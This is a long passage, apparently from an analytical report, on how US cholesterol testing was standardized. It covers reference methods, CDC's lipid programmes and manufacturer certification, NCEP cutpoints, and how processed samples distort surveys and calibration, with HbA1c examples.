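The two methods became the upper part of the National Reference System for Cholesterol, which grew out of work that the National Committee for Clinical Laboratory Standards undertook in 1977. The system arranged methods and materials in a hierarchy, with the definitive method and pure cholesterol from the Bureau at the top and CDC's Abell-Kendall reference method below them. These were the first links in the calibration chain that leads to a patient's result. The system did not require every laboratory to use the same method. GAO notes that the definitive method was too costly and slow for clinical laboratories, and that the reference method was impractical for most of them.

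The two methods gave the same values for solutions of pure cholesterol, but Abell-Kendall averaged 1.6% higher for serum, whether fresh, frozen or freeze-dried (Ellerbe and colleagues, *A Comparison of Results for Cholesterol in Human Serum*, 1990). The agreement on pure solutions made a fault in the standards unlikely, so something in serum other than cholesterol was probably also producing colour.

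Bernert and colleagues looked for the source of the difference in a well-studied reference serum and published their results in *Factors influencing the accuracy of the national reference system total cholesterol reference method* (1991). More than half of the difference came from other sterols, some that the body turns into cholesterol and some from plants in the diet. Hexane extracts these sterols along with cholesterol, and they turn green as cholesterol does. Oxidized cholesterol may have accounted for up to another 20%, and most of it was probably in the serum before the analysis began. Impurities in the standard and unsplit esters contributed very little.

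At a true value of 200 mg/dL, the difference is about 3 mg/dL. Ellerbe and colleagues judged it clinically insignificant, and Bernert and colleagues considered the method still fit to be a reference because the bias was small and consistent from sample to sample. Consistency matters more than size here because a steady 1.6% bias changes the scale in the same way for nearly everyone, while an error that varied from patient to patient would leave no fixed scale. People with unusually large amounts of plant sterols in their blood would be an exception.

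CDC kept the Abell-Kendall method when it set up its international network of reference laboratories in the late 1980s, although more accurate mass-spectrometric methods already existed. Miida explains that CDC did so to maintain continuity with Framingham and the Lipid Research Clinics trial. Myers, Kimberly and colleagues (2000) similarly point out in *A Reference Method Laboratory Network for Cholesterol* that the cholesterol values at which American guidelines recommended action came from studies whose laboratories had traced their results to CDC's method.

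The guidelines defined high cholesterol as 240 mg/dL or above, which is about 236 on the definitive scale. If laboratories had switched to that scale while doctors kept using 240, people with Abell-Kendall results from 240 to just under 244 would have dropped out of the high category. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Lipid Standardization in the United States* (Hoerger, Wittenborn and Young, 2011) describes the cholesterol of American men around 1990 as roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 202 and a standard deviation of about 40. On that distribution, about two men in every hundred would have changed category without any change in their blood. The 1.6% difference between the scales is trivial for one patient, whose cholesterol varies by several percent from week to week, but it matters for a national screening campaign.

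The guideline committee could have moved the cutoff to 236 at the same time, so the argument for continuity is partly about convenience and the risk of confusion. That argument is also weaker for Framingham than for the trial. Framingham started four years before Abell and colleagues published their method and about a decade before CDC's programmes, so neither could have made its earliest values accurate. The trial began in 1973, when CDC's system was well established.

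Keeping a biased method as the reference also risks letting the bias change without anyone noticing. CDC guards against this by calibrating the Abell-Kendall method with NIST's pure cholesterol and periodically comparing its results with those from isotope dilution, the definitive method, to check that the familiar scale hasn't shifted.

CDC has since developed its own mass-spectrometric procedure. In *Proposed serum cholesterol reference measurement procedure by gas chromatography-isotope dilution mass spectrometry* (2011), Edwards and colleagues found that Abell-Kendall still read 1.6% higher than the new procedure on average. This was two decades after Ellerbe's comparison, so it is good evidence that the old method had not drifted. The new procedure differed from NIST's by 0.5%, and none of the seven other sterols that the chemists added to serum affected its results. The chemists announced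 that CDC would adopt it.

More than a decade later, CDC runs both methods. CDC's *CVD Reference Laboratory* lists Abell-Kendall and mass spectrometry for total cholesterol, and CDC's *Total Cholesterol (TC) Certification Protocol Using TC-IDMS RMP* (2022) allows manufacturers to compare their methods with either. The choice can affect whether a routine method passes. One that reads 4% above the mass-spectrometric value is only about 2.4% above the Abell-Kendall value, so with a 3% limit it fails against mass spectrometry but passes against Abell-Kendall. For LDL and HDL cholesterol, Miida reports that CDC's programmes still depend on Abell-Kendall because there is too little data on how much the two methods differ in those fractions. Miida also worries that Abell-Kendall requires so much manual skill that there may soon be no one to carry it on.

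### The Lipid Standardization Program

CDC's reference method in Atlanta can help a study elsewhere only if the study's laboratory can compare its results with those from the reference method. CDC's Lipid Standardization Program (LSP) allows this by sending laboratories serum whose cholesterol CDC has already measured.

Myers and colleagues describe how CDC made its serum pools. Staff collected donors' blood in glass containers without adding water, an anticoagulant or any other chemical, and combined serum from different donors to reach the concentration they wanted. They filtered the serum to remove bacteria, sealed it in vials and stored it at −60 °C or below, where it kept for about two years. To set the target value, CDC's laboratory measured each pool four times in each of 12 separate runs and averaged the 48 results, which leaves very little random error.

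The vials carry coded labels that hide how much cholesterol they contain, but participants know that they are being tested and could take the same extra care that Finkel and Rowen suspected in the surveys. Such care is harder to keep up in this programme, because it asks for many results over a long period. CDC's 2004 summary, *Cardiovascular Disease*, describes a three-part entry process of repeated analyses, after which CDC considered a laboratory standardized and sent it new samples every quarter. *The extended lipid panel assay* (2020) describes one participant's routine. Each quarter, the laboratory measured three sera in duplicate on four occasions three weeks apart, which gave eight results for each serum, enough to estimate both the laboratory's bias and its scatter.

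CDC judges the two separately, and CDC's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the limits for total cholesterol.

| Target value of the pool | Largest bias | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 149.9 mg/dL | 3% | 4.0 mg/dL |
| Above 149.9 mg/dL | 3% | 3% |

If the target is 200 mg/dL, a laboratory's results must average between 194 and 206, with a standard deviation of no more than 6. Tonks's rule would have accepted any single result from 180 to 220. Samples with low concentrations have a fixed limit of 4.0 mg/dL, which equals 4% at 100 mg/dL, because they are harder to measure to within a given percentage. A laboratory with two instruments must qualify each one.

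According to CDC's *Lipid Standardization Program*, most ordinary proficiency testing grades laboratories against their peer group and uses processed samples, which organisers send only a few times a year. The automated method in Finkel and Miller's survey would have passed such a test, but its bias was four times the LSP's limit. However, GAO found that the College of American Pathologists also showed its participants how they compared with CDC's reference value. The LSP cannot legally replace proficiency testing, because CDC is not an approved provider under CLIA, the federal law on clinical laboratories. A laboratory that tests patients as well as research samples therefore has to take part in both.

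Frequent results can also expose a manufacturer's fault. Danilenko (2021), a CDC chemist, recalls in *CDC's Progress on CVD Biomarker Standardization* that the programme once detected a small shift in one manufacturer's calibration. CDC found the source, and the manufacturer corrected the problem before it affected patients.

The LSP's effect on its participants' results is harder to establish. Hoerger and colleagues could analyse only the years from 1999, when CDC began to keep electronic records. Average bias, ignoring its direction, fell from 1.9% in 1999 to 1.2% in 2007, and no laboratory exceeded the limit for scatter. But there were only 4 to 60 observations a year, too few to establish a trend, and the programme was already about four decades old by 1999. The participants were also mostly specialist laboratories that had volunteered. Their results show that good laboratories could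 meet limits of 3%, but not how many would have done so without CDC's help.

The LSP gave the major studies a common scale, but most patients had their cholesterol measured in laboratories that had never received CDC's serum. The program served little more than 100 laboratories at a time in the 2000s, while the federal government had registered over 150,000 by 1994.

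## Cholesterol cutpoints, accuracy goals and manufacturer certification, 1985 to the 2000s

CDC's serum went mainly to research laboratories, but in 1985 the US National Institutes of Health launched the National Cholesterol Education Program (NCEP), which sent millions of ordinary patients for cholesterol tests. The Lipid Research Clinics trial had reported its results the year before, and a conference of experts had concluded that lowering high cholesterol reduces the risk of heart disease. The NCEP urged Americans to know their cholesterol number. According to GAO, by 1991 about 64% of adults in a typical state said they had been tested in the past five years.

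NCEP's guidelines, first issued in 1987, classified total cholesterol as desirable (below 200 mg/dL), borderline high (200 to 239) or high (240 or more). The risk of heart disease rises gradually with cholesterol, but the doctor's next step changed at 240. Under the 1993 version, everyone in the high category needed a fuller analysis that included LDL cholesterol, which determined whether to recommend a diet or drugs. People in the borderline category needed this analysis only if they had low HDL cholesterol or at least two other risk factors.

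Suppose a laboratory's results are 5% too high. A man with a true value of 230 gets a result of 241.5 and moves from borderline to high. The same happens to everyone with a true value between about 229 (240 ÷ 1.05) and 240. The table shows how many men a 5% bias would affect, based on the distribution of American men's cholesterol from Hoerger and colleagues.

| Laboratory's bias | Reported below 200 | Reported 200 to 239 | Reported 240 or more | Men in the wrong category |
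|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 34.6% | 17.4% | 0% |
| +5% | 38.8% | 35.6% | 25.6% | 17% |
| −5% | 58.3% | 31.1% | 10.6% | 17% |

A bias of +5% increases the number of men in the high category by almost half, while a bias of −5% causes about two in five of the men who belong there to be missed. These effects are large because the average American adult had a cholesterol of about 205, so many people were close to a cutpoint.

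### The goals of 3% and 8.9%

In 1988 a panel of laboratory experts convened by NCEP reported that American cholesterol testing was considerably inaccurate. It recommended that every laboratory keep its bias within 3% and its CV within 3%. Together these limits give a goal for the total error of a single measurement:

3% + (1.96 × 3%) = 8.88%, or about 8.9%

The factor is 1.96 because 95% of normally distributed results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of their mean. For a true value of 200, the 8.9% goal allows results from 182.2 to 217.8. The panel set an interim goal of 14.2% and wanted laboratories to reach 8.9% by 1992. The legal limit for proficiency testing is slightly looser, at 10%.

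A laboratory can meet the goal for total error while exceeding the 3% limit for either bias or CV. With a CV of 1.5% and a bias of 5.9%, for example, it would have a total error of 8.8%, but it would put more than one man in six in the wrong category. CDC's *Total Cholesterol Certification Protocol for Manufacturers* (2004) therefore requires methods to meet the two limits separately.

Even a laboratory that meets both limits cannot establish a patient's usual cholesterol from one test. GAO cites a review of 30 studies in which cholesterol varied within a person by 6.1% on average. Independent sources of scatter combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total error becomes 3 + 1.96 × √(3² + 6.1²), or about 16%. Someone whose usual level is 240 mg/dL could get any result from 201 to 279. Averaging two tests narrows the range to about 210 to 270. NCEP told doctors to average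 two tests and add a third if the first two differed by 30 mg/dL or more.

### Why CDC turned to manufacturers

The panel wanted every laboratory's results to be traceable to the national reference system, but there were too many laboratories for CDC to compare each one with its reference method. In April 1994, CDC counted only 45 manufacturers, which made 166 systems for measuring total cholesterol. Correcting one manufacturer's calibrator would help every laboratory that used it.

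In 1989 CDC set up the Cholesterol Reference Method Laboratory Network (CRMLN) to give manufacturers access to the reference method. The network began with nine American laboratories already experienced with the Abell-Kendall method, which were trained to perform it exactly as CDC did. By 2000 it had five American members and six abroad. Participation was voluntary for manufacturers.

Under the 2004 protocol, a manufacturer seeking a certificate first collects blood samples from at least 40 people and uses them fresh to avoid matrix effects. About three fifths of the samples must have cholesterol between 181 and 260 mg/dL, the region around the two cutpoints, and the rest extend the range down to 120 and up to 400.

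The manufacturer divides each sample and measures one portion by its routine method, following its customer instructions. It analyses two samples in each of 20 runs and recalibrates the instrument for each run. Each run also includes the same control serum, and the 20 control results provide the CV. The manufacturer freezes the other portions and sends them to a network laboratory, which measures them by the Abell-Kendall method. The network laboratory starts only after it has the manufacturer's results, so the manufacturer cannot adjust its results to match the reference values.

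The network laboratory then fits a straight line to the paired results. Suppose the line is:

routine result = (1.10 × reference result) − 22

When the reference result is 200, this line gives 198, a bias of −1%. At 240 it gives 242, a bias of +0.8%. Both are within the limit of 3%. The method must also meet these conditions:

- The squared correlation between the two sets of results must exceed 0.975, which means that the points lie close to the line.
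- The average bias must not exceed 3%.
- The average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, must not exceed 3% either, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out.
- The CV must not exceed 3%.
- The two methods may disagree unusually widely on no more than one sample, which the laboratory can then discard.

CDC allows an extra 0.3% of bias because the network laboratory's own result may be slightly off.

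The invented method above could pass because most of the samples lie near the cutpoints, where it is accurate, even though it would report 110 for a true value of 120, an error of more than 8%. Concentrating samples near the cutpoints made sense when doctors mainly needed to know whether a patient was above 200 or 240. Treatment goals are now much lower, and Danilenko wrote in 2021 that CDC was changing its protocols to better assess how methods perform at low concentrations.

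A manufacturer that passes receives a two-year Certificate of Traceability for one combination of instrument, reagents and calibrator. The basic comparison cost $5,000 in 2004. The protocol checks "the calibration, not the robustness" of a method. For example, it excludes samples from patients with jaundice or very high triglycerides, and it requires the instrument to be in peak condition. A certified method may therefore give wrong results for an unusual patient, and a later batch of calibrator may have a different bias.

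Because a laboratory can also run a good system badly, CDC's *Certification Protocol for Clinical Laboratories* (2004) encourages laboratories to have their own results checked even if the manufacturer has a certificate. Laboratories submit only six patient samples, and their certificate lasts six months.

### Whose bias was below 3%?

The network's reference laboratories easily met the 3% limit. CDC sent them coded serum every month and required their results to agree with its own within 1%. For December 1995 to February 2000, Myers and colleagues found an average bias of 0.01%, with 90% of individual biases between −0.7% and +0.7%, and a collective CV of 0.33%. The laboratories met the accuracy criterion 97% of the time. A laboratory that repeatedly missed the criterion had to stop offering reference measurements until it had fixed the problem.

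Those results came from about a dozen specialist laboratories using a slow manual procedure. Routine laboratories did less well, according to figures from GAO and from Hoerger and colleagues.

| Group | Date | Share with bias within 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories in a Veterans Affairs programme | by 1994 | 63% of laboratories |
| Systems in a joint study by CAP and CDC | published 1993 | 24 of 37 systems |
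| Clinical laboratories seeking a network certificate | 2000 | 82% of results submitted |
| Clinical laboratories seeking a network certificate | 2009 | 88% of results submitted |
| Method groups in CAP surveys | 2000 | 30 of 34 groups |
| Method groups in CAP surveys | 2006 | 20 of 21 groups |

The rows for systems and method groups give averages across many laboratories, so an individual laboratory could have a larger bias even if its group was within the limit.

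The joint study by CAP and CDC also shows why a national average is a poor measure of agreement. The organisers selected 997 laboratories, mostly in hospitals, to analyse serum that had been frozen but not otherwise processed. The results averaged only 0.1% above the reference value, but the average biases of the different systems ranged from −5.6% to +6.3%. A patient with a true value of 228 would have got 215 from the lowest system and 242 from the highest. Judging by the number of laboratories listed for each system, about three in ten used one with a bias above 3%.

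Myers and colleagues cite a similar CAP study from 1994 as a sign of excellent agreement with the reference method. The average bias in that study was −0.05%, but equally large differences between systems could have cancelled out in the average.

CDC officials told GAO that the network had by then certified about 95% of the most common types of instrument system, though certification did not guarantee accurate results at the hospitals that used them.

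CDC's *Clinical Laboratory Measurements Traceable to the National Reference System for Cholesterol* (1994) gives a national target for 2000 of at least 90% of clinical laboratories meeting the accuracy standard. There were no figures for all laboratories, but even among the volunteers seeking certificates that year, only 82% of results met the standard.

By 2009, between 98.6% and 100% of participants in CAP's new accuracy-based survey, depending on the sample, were within 10% of the target for total cholesterol. The survey used samples chosen to avoid the effects of processing. Results for HDL cholesterol were worse. On one sample, only 77% of laboratories were within 13% of the target. The participants were also volunteers, and 10% is a much looser limit than 3%.

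More recently, Danilenko reported that calibration bias had improved notably in certification data, but that the bias for an individual patient's sample could still be high. CDC has begun to include the bias of individual samples in certification. It still limits both average bias and CV to 3% for total cholesterol. The network remains active, and CDC's *Certificate of Analytical Quality* (2026) records that a member laboratory in Cincinnati met the performance criteria from August 2025 to January 2026.

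### Desktop analysers and home tests

GAO's 1994 review found that testing was reasonably accurate in research, clinical and hospital laboratories under controlled conditions, but there was much less evidence about doctors' offices and public screenings. Doctors' offices made up 59% of registered laboratories, and many used small desktop analysers. NCEP held these analysers to the same limits as large instruments.

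GAO describes a comparison of five desktop analysers under tightly controlled conditions. Two had biases below 2% and put 94% and 95% of samples in the correct category. The other three had biases of 5% to 10% and categorised 74% to 83% correctly.

A second comparison, from 1993, used blood from a finger prick as well as from a vein, and none of its five devices met NCEP's recommendations. The Abbott Vision, one of the two accurate devices in the first comparison, read 8.4% too high on finger-prick blood but only 4.0% too high on whole blood from a vein. The QuickRead gave false positives for 38% of finger-prick samples, and the Liposcan gave false negatives for 37%. Results from carefully collected samples were therefore a poor guide to how such devices would perform at a health fair.

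Consumers could also buy a home test, the AccuMeter. In a study of 100 patients, its average bias was within 3%, but its average absolute error was more than 5%. Between 18% and 20% of its results differed from the reference value by more than 8.9%. The Food and Drug Administration had cleared it as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, a standard that did not require it to meet NCEP's goals.

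The health department objected that laboratories nationwide were more accurate than GAO's draft suggested. GAO replied that work on the question was continuing. Its final report still concluded that nobody could know whether laboratories were meeting the goals, because there was too little information about many of the places that tested patients.

### How much credit certification deserves

Laboratories were also adopting enzymatic methods and automated instruments, which would probably have improved agreement without any certificates. The timing helps to separate the two effects. GAO gives these between-laboratory CVs for cholesterol in CAP's surveys:

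| Year | Between-laboratory CV |
|---|---|
| 1949 | 23.7% |
| 1969 | 18.5% |
| 1980 | 11.1% |
| 1983 | 6.4% |
| 1986 | 6.2% |
| 1990 | 5.5% to 7.2% |

Nearly all of this improvement came before the network existed, so better methods and instruments are a more likely explanation than certification. Some manufacturers may also have used CDC's earlier reference materials.

Certification more plausibly explains the later fall in bias between methods. In CAP's 1985 survey, 15 of 30 method groups differed from the average of all methods by more than 3%, compared with one of 20 in 2009. Automation makes an instrument more consistent, but it doesn't correct a calibrator with the wrong value. Most systems in the joint study by CAP and CDC already used modern enzymatic methods, yet their results disagreed widely. The network gave manufacturers a direct way to find and correct calibration errors.

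But no comparable group of manufacturers lacked access to the network, so other explanations remain possible. The number of method groups fell by a third between 1985 and 2009, and some of the most biased systems may simply have left the market. The typical CV within a method group also fell, from 5.2% to 2.2%. Certification probably contributed less to this drop, because it tests precision at the manufacturer's site and does not change how carefully hospital staff run the instrument.

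Hoerger and colleagues estimate that, based on the 1985 survey, method bias would have put about 14% of men in the wrong cholesterol category, compared with about 5% based on the 2009 survey. But both surveys used processed samples, which can give a false picture of bias. Surveys from 2000 to 2006 used better samples with values confirmed by CDC, and the estimated share fell from 3.9% to 2.3% over that period. The 2006 share is lower than the 2009 share, which suggests that the two sets of surveys are not comparable. All these estimates leave out random error and the natural variation in a person's cholesterol.

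### The cost-benefit study

In 2008 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute withdrew its funding from the LSP, CDC's programme for research laboratories. A steering committee on standardization then asked for a study of whether the LSP and the CRMLN were worth their cost of $1.7 million a year. Hoerger and colleagues published the study in 2011.

One estimate of the value of cholesterol standardization was based on earlier research that attributed 1.35 million life-years gained in 2000 to lower cholesterol and statin treatment since 1980. Four experts estimated what share of the reduction in cholesterol was due to standardization. Their median answer was 5%, which gives about 67,600 life-years, worth $7.6 billion at $113,000 each. A more cautious calculation, with a share of 0.5% and $50,000 per life-year, gave $338 million.

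The expert estimates are the weakest part of the study. They ranged from 2–3% to more than 50%, and the experts said the share was hard to estimate. Some of the experts sat on the steering committee that had requested the study. The calculation also gives the programmes credit for a share of the lives that treatment extended, but omits the cost of the drugs and medical care involved and what laboratories and manufacturers spent on taking part. Because it treats the LSP and the CRMLN together, it cannot show the separate effect of certifying manufacturers.

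The conclusion that the programmes were worth their annual budget of $1.7 million is much more certain than the $7.6 billion estimate. At $50,000 per life-year, they would cover that budget by saving 34 life-years a year, or about 0.0025% of the total attributed to lower cholesterol and statins. The benefit of continuing them could still be smaller than their past benefit, because manufacturers would not immediately lose their calibrations if the programmes closed. Hoerger and colleagues expected results to drift away from true values after a closure, but thought bias was unlikely to return to its 1980 level.

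## Why processed samples misled surveys and calibrators

CAP's 1985 survey of cholesterol methods used processed serum, so some of the disagreement it found may have come from the serum itself. Organisers process their samples because fresh serum spoils within days and one donor can supply only a few hundred laboratories. Freeze-dried serum from the German survey organiser INSTAND keeps for three years in a refrigerator, according to *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data through the sporadic inclusion* (Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026).

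### What processing does to serum and blood

An organiser usually starts by pooling serum from several donors. This dilutes anything unusual in one person's blood, but Miller, Schimmel and colleagues (2018) warn in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1* that a pool can behave differently from the individual sera in it. To reach concentrations that few donors have, the organiser may add more of the substance being measured. The added substance may differ in chemical form from a patient's own or attach to different proteins. Preservatives stop bacteria from growing but can interfere with a test. Sodium azide, for example, inhibits peroxidase, the enzyme that produces the dye in the routine cholesterol test.

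Freeze-drying removes the water from serum under vacuum, and the laboratory later adds it back. Freezing and drying can break the lipoprotein particles that carry cholesterol or make them clump together, which leaves the restored serum cloudy. The routine enzymes can reach the cholesterol only after detergents in the reagent have opened the particles. If drying has made the particles harder to open, a method that takes its reading after the reaction finishes may still measure all the cholesterol, while one that reads earlier will miss some. Cloudiness also blocks light, as does the dye that the reaction produces. An instrument that also measures the sample before the dye forms can subtract the effect of cloudiness, but one that takes a single reading counts it as cholesterol.

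The Abell-Kendall method largely avoids both problems because it breaks the particles down with alkali and extracts the cholesterol. A processed sample can therefore have a correct reference value even when a routine method measures it inaccurately.

Freezing blood for HbA1c testing bursts the red cells. Ngueanchanthong, Apiratmateekul and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Factors Affecting the Commutability of Hemoglobin A1C Frozen Pooled Blood*, compared processed blood with 24 patient samples on five methods. Three of their four frozen pools gave discrepant results on boronate affinity chromatography but behaved like patients' blood on the other methods. Blood incubated with glucose to raise its HbA1c also gave discrepant results on the ion-exchange method. The researchers attribute the discrepancies to burst cells. But the processed samples that passed also scored high on their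 index of cell damage (82% and 86%, against 87% to 99% for those that failed), so there was probably another cause as well.

A lightly processed sample can match patient samples less closely than a heavily processed one. *Impact of the manufacturing process on the commutability of erythropoietin control materials* reports an example for erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red cell production. The least processed material, a frozen serum pool, fell outside the range of the patient samples in at least one comparison of methods. Some materials that the manufacturer had freeze-dried, diluted or spiked came closer to the patients' average.

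### How a good method fails and a biased one passes

Suppose two cholesterol methods, X and Y, both give correct results for patients. A survey organiser sends out a processed sample containing 200 mg/dL, and Method Y measures it 8% too low.

| | Patient's sample, true value 200 | Processed sample, true value 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Method X | 200 | 200 |
| Method Y | 200 | 184 |
| Method Y after recalibration | 217 | 200 |

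A survey with a reference target would wrongly report a bias of −8% for Method Y, even though its patient results are correct. If the manufacturer trusts the survey and adjusts the calibration until the method reads 200 for the processed sample, every result will rise by about 8.7% (200 ÷ 184). The next survey will show no bias, but a patient with a true value of 200 will get a result of 217. Everyone with a true value between about 221 and 240 will move into the high category. That is about 15 in every 100 men, based on the distribution of American men's cholesterol used for the earlier estimates.

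Peer-group grading would avoid the false alarm, but it would also give users of Method Y full marks after the recalibration.

### Cholesterol in fresh and processed serum

Chemists in central Virginia met this problem when they tried to bring their laboratories within the national cholesterol goals. In *Regional interlaboratory standardization of determinations of cholesterol, high-density lipoprotein cholesterol, and triglycerides*, Tetrault, Miller and Chinchilli (1990) found that pools of frozen serum shifted cholesterol results by more than 3% in seven of 11 laboratories. They concluded that only fresh, never-frozen serum could show how accurate a laboratory was, and calculated that detecting a 3% bias reliably would take at least 23 such samples.

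A larger study, *Matrix effects on proficiency testing materials* (Naito, Kwak and colleagues, 1993), tested CAP's own survey material. It selected 112 Veterans Affairs laboratories whose results on fresh serum were already within 3% of CDC's reference values. Each laboratory received fresh serum and CAP's 1990 survey samples by overnight mail and measured both three times in the same run. The table shows how far the survey material shifted each instrument group's results.

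| Instruments | Error caused by the survey material |
|---|---|
| du Pont Dimension | −8.9% |
| Beckman CX4, CX5 and CX7 | −5.5% |
| Instrumentation Laboratory Monarch | −3.1% |
| Baxter Paramax | −2.4% |
| Abbott Spectrum | −0.3% |
| Hitachi 704 to 747 | +0.4% |
| Technicon SMAC and RA | +1.3% |
| Kodak Ektachem 400, 500 and 700 | +4.4% |

The effect was statistically significant in six of the eight groups. In four it exceeded 3%, so half of the groups would have appeared to miss the national goal for bias even though their results on fresh serum met it. In CAP's 1985 survey, half of the method groups had also differed from the average of all methods by more than 3%. The match may be a coincidence, since the instruments and samples had changed, but it makes the 1985 figures weak evidence of how biased patients' results were. The estimate that method bias put 14% of men in the wrong cholesterol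 category is based on those figures.

A reference serum from the national measurement institute produced discrepancies similar to those with CAP's material, according to a US National Institutes of Health project summary listed in the grants database Grantome. The summary identifies freeze-drying as a key cause.

Cholesterol methods appeared to agree much more closely when they were tested with better samples. In *Measurements for 8 Common Analytes in Native Sera Identify Inadequate Standardization* (2014), Stepman, Tiikkainen and colleagues sent 63 laboratories 20 sera, each from a single donor and frozen soon after collection. For total cholesterol, each of the six manufacturers' systems averaged within 4% of the reference value, but not all were within 2%. Methods had also improved since 1990, so better samples do not explain the whole difference.

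Methods agreed less well on HDL and LDL cholesterol. A typical laboratory's results scattered by about 1% around the average of its own method group, but by 2.6% for HDL and 2.9% for LDL around the average of all methods. Stepman and colleagues suspect that substances in individual patients' sera affected the methods differently. Pooling the sera would have diluted these substances and hidden some of the disagreement.

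In May 2024 INSTAND sent German laboratories four fresh sera and two of its usual freeze-dried samples, and received nearly 400 results for each. Vierbaum and colleagues report that the two kinds of sample mostly gave similar biases across the tests they examined, including cholesterol. But some of the five other freeze-dried batches they examined, which came from other surveys, had much larger biases than those two, and cholesterol was one of the tests most affected. One good batch therefore doesn't guarantee that a supplier's next batch will be good. For cholesterol, they accepted a difference of up to 6% between fresh and freeze-dried samples. This is twice the American limit for a method's bias, so an acceptable sample could still make a good method appear to miss that limit.

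### Three HbA1c devices calibrated with frozen blood

In 2014 Erna Lenters-Westra and Robbert Slingerland published an evaluation of seven point-of-care HbA1c instruments, small analysers that give a result while the patient waits. They first tested the instruments that could handle frozen blood on frozen samples with known reference values, and found hardly any bias. When Lenters-Westra moved on to fresh blood from patients, three instruments, the Quo-Test, the Quo-Lab and the InnovaStar, gave results that were too low, as she describes in an interview about the study (*Three of 7 Hemoglobin A1c Point-of-Care Instruments Do Not Meet Generally*, Lenters-Westra, 2014). She assumed at first that the first patient's blood was unusual, but the second sample was low too. She checked her work and found no mistake, then measured the same samples fresh and frozen and got different answers. She did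 not know what freezing had changed.

The results were probably low because the manufacturers had calibrated the instruments with frozen blood. These instruments responded more strongly to frozen blood than to fresh, so calibrating them to read frozen samples correctly made them read patients' fresh samples too low. Lenters-Westra pointed out that doctors who relied on the results might treat patients less strictly than they should, leaving them at greater risk of complications. The international calibration material came with instructions to check whether frozen blood suited the manufacturer's method, including how to do the check.

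Lenters-Westra thought that compulsory external quality assessment would probably have alerted the manufacturers to the problem, but a survey that used frozen blood would have missed it, as her own preliminary test did. So she recommended fresh blood for surveys and certification as well as for calibrating these instruments.

The manufacturer of the InnovaStar switched to fresh blood for calibration, which reduced the bias, according to *Are Hemoglobin A1c Point-of-Care analyzers fit for purpose?*, a later evaluation of six devices by Lenters-Westra and English. The InnovaStar still misread frozen blood, as did a newer device, the QuikRead go. Freeze-dried blood suited only one of the six devices, and the other five read it much too high. The evidence on the Quo-Test is mixed. *Comparison of a point-of-care analyser for the determination of HbA1c* reports good agreement with a laboratory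 method, even for blood stored for up to 28 days at −20 °C. Lenters-Westra had stored her samples at −80 °C, and the manufacturer may have changed the calibration between the two studies, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

Freeze-dried blood causes problems even for the HbA1c reference measurement procedure, which chemists have validated only for fresh whole blood. In the 2021 EurA1c survey, an international survey of HbA1c laboratories, the procedure gave 43.6 and 59.0 mmol/mol for two freeze-dried samples. The organisers instead set the targets at 45.2 and 61.6 mmol/mol, the averages from other methods calibrated against the reference procedure, partly because the reference procedure's own values were too far from the participants' average. Matrix effects also hampered attempts to give all HbA1c methods a common calibrator.

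### Two ways to test a material

To test whether a material is commutable, chemists measure it by two methods alongside patient samples. In the older approach, they plot the patient results from one method against those from the other and fit a regression line. They then draw a 95% prediction interval around the line, a band that should contain 95% of further patient samples. If the material falls inside the interval, they call it commutable.

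The width of the interval depends on how widely the two methods scatter. Nilsson, Budd and colleagues (2018), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 2*, analyse the difference between two methods' results for a patient. If each method measures the sample three times, the random part of that difference has a standard deviation of:

√(s² + x²/3 + y²/3)

Here x and y are the standard deviations of repeated measurements by the two methods, and s is the spread caused by substances peculiar to each patient's sample. More repeats reduce the effect of x and y but not of s. If x and y are both 1.5% and s is 1%, the formula gives 1.6%, and the interval extends roughly 3.2% on either side of the line. The processed sample that Method Y misread by 8% would fail. If s is 4.5%, the interval extends about 9.3% either way, and the same sample would pass. Worse methods therefore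 get wider limits, as they did under Tonks's rule for allowable error.

Nilsson and colleagues add that when a material falls inside the interval, the test has only failed to find a difference from patients' samples, which doesn't show that the material behaves like them. A material whose true discrepancy lies exactly on the limit would pass about half the time.

The IFCC working group's approach uses a fixed criterion. Chemists calculate how far the two methods differ on the material and subtract how far they differ, on average, on patient samples of similar concentration. They then compare this difference in bias, with its uncertainty, with a limit that they have set in advance from medical needs. The limit is the same for every pair of methods. With a limit of 3%, three invented materials would get these verdicts:

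| Difference in bias | Range including uncertainty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −1% ± 1% | −2% to 0% | Commutable |
| −2.5% ± 1% | −3.5% to −1.5% | Inconclusive |
| −8% ± 1% | −9% to −7% | Not commutable |

Greater scatter now widens the uncertainty and makes an inconclusive verdict more likely, whereas under the older approach it made a pass more likely. To keep the uncertainty below half the limit, the working group recommends using at least 30 patient samples, preferably measured three times each. It also recommends measuring the material at five or more points in the run, in case the instrument drifts. For a single material, that comes to at least 105 measurements by each method. A companion paper, *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 3* (Budd, Weykamp and colleagues, 2018), offers another test, for calibrators only, that checks whether calibrating with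 the material makes patients' results agree.

Miller and colleagues allow chemists to relax the fixed criterion when no available material can meet it, provided that using the material would still improve medical decisions. The verdict on a material strictly applies only to the batch of reagents in the experiment, so a manufacturer that changes its reagents may have to repeat the experiment.

In *Can Reference Materials Prepared Following CLSI C37-A Be Utilized Without Commutability Assessment?*, Seo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) applied both approaches to 11 serum pools from a Korean standardization programme. The programme had followed a guideline for making commutable cholesterol materials, preparing the pools much as CDC prepared its own, and had frozen them at −80 °C. The researchers compared six methods in 15 pairs. For total cholesterol, each pool passed the fixed 3% criterion in eight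 to ten pairs. Most of the failures and inconclusive results involved the Siemens method, which was in five of the 15 pairs. Under the prediction interval, four of the pools passed in all 15 pairs.

The same pools were less suitable for HDL and LDL cholesterol, and one met the fixed criterion for LDL with only one pair of methods. The two pools with the most triglycerides did worst, and in an earlier survey one of them had lowered the LDL pass rates of laboratories that used certain methods. Seo and colleagues tested only 20 patient samples. They had also frozen these samples, so they could not have detected any effect that freezing had on both the pools and the patient samples.

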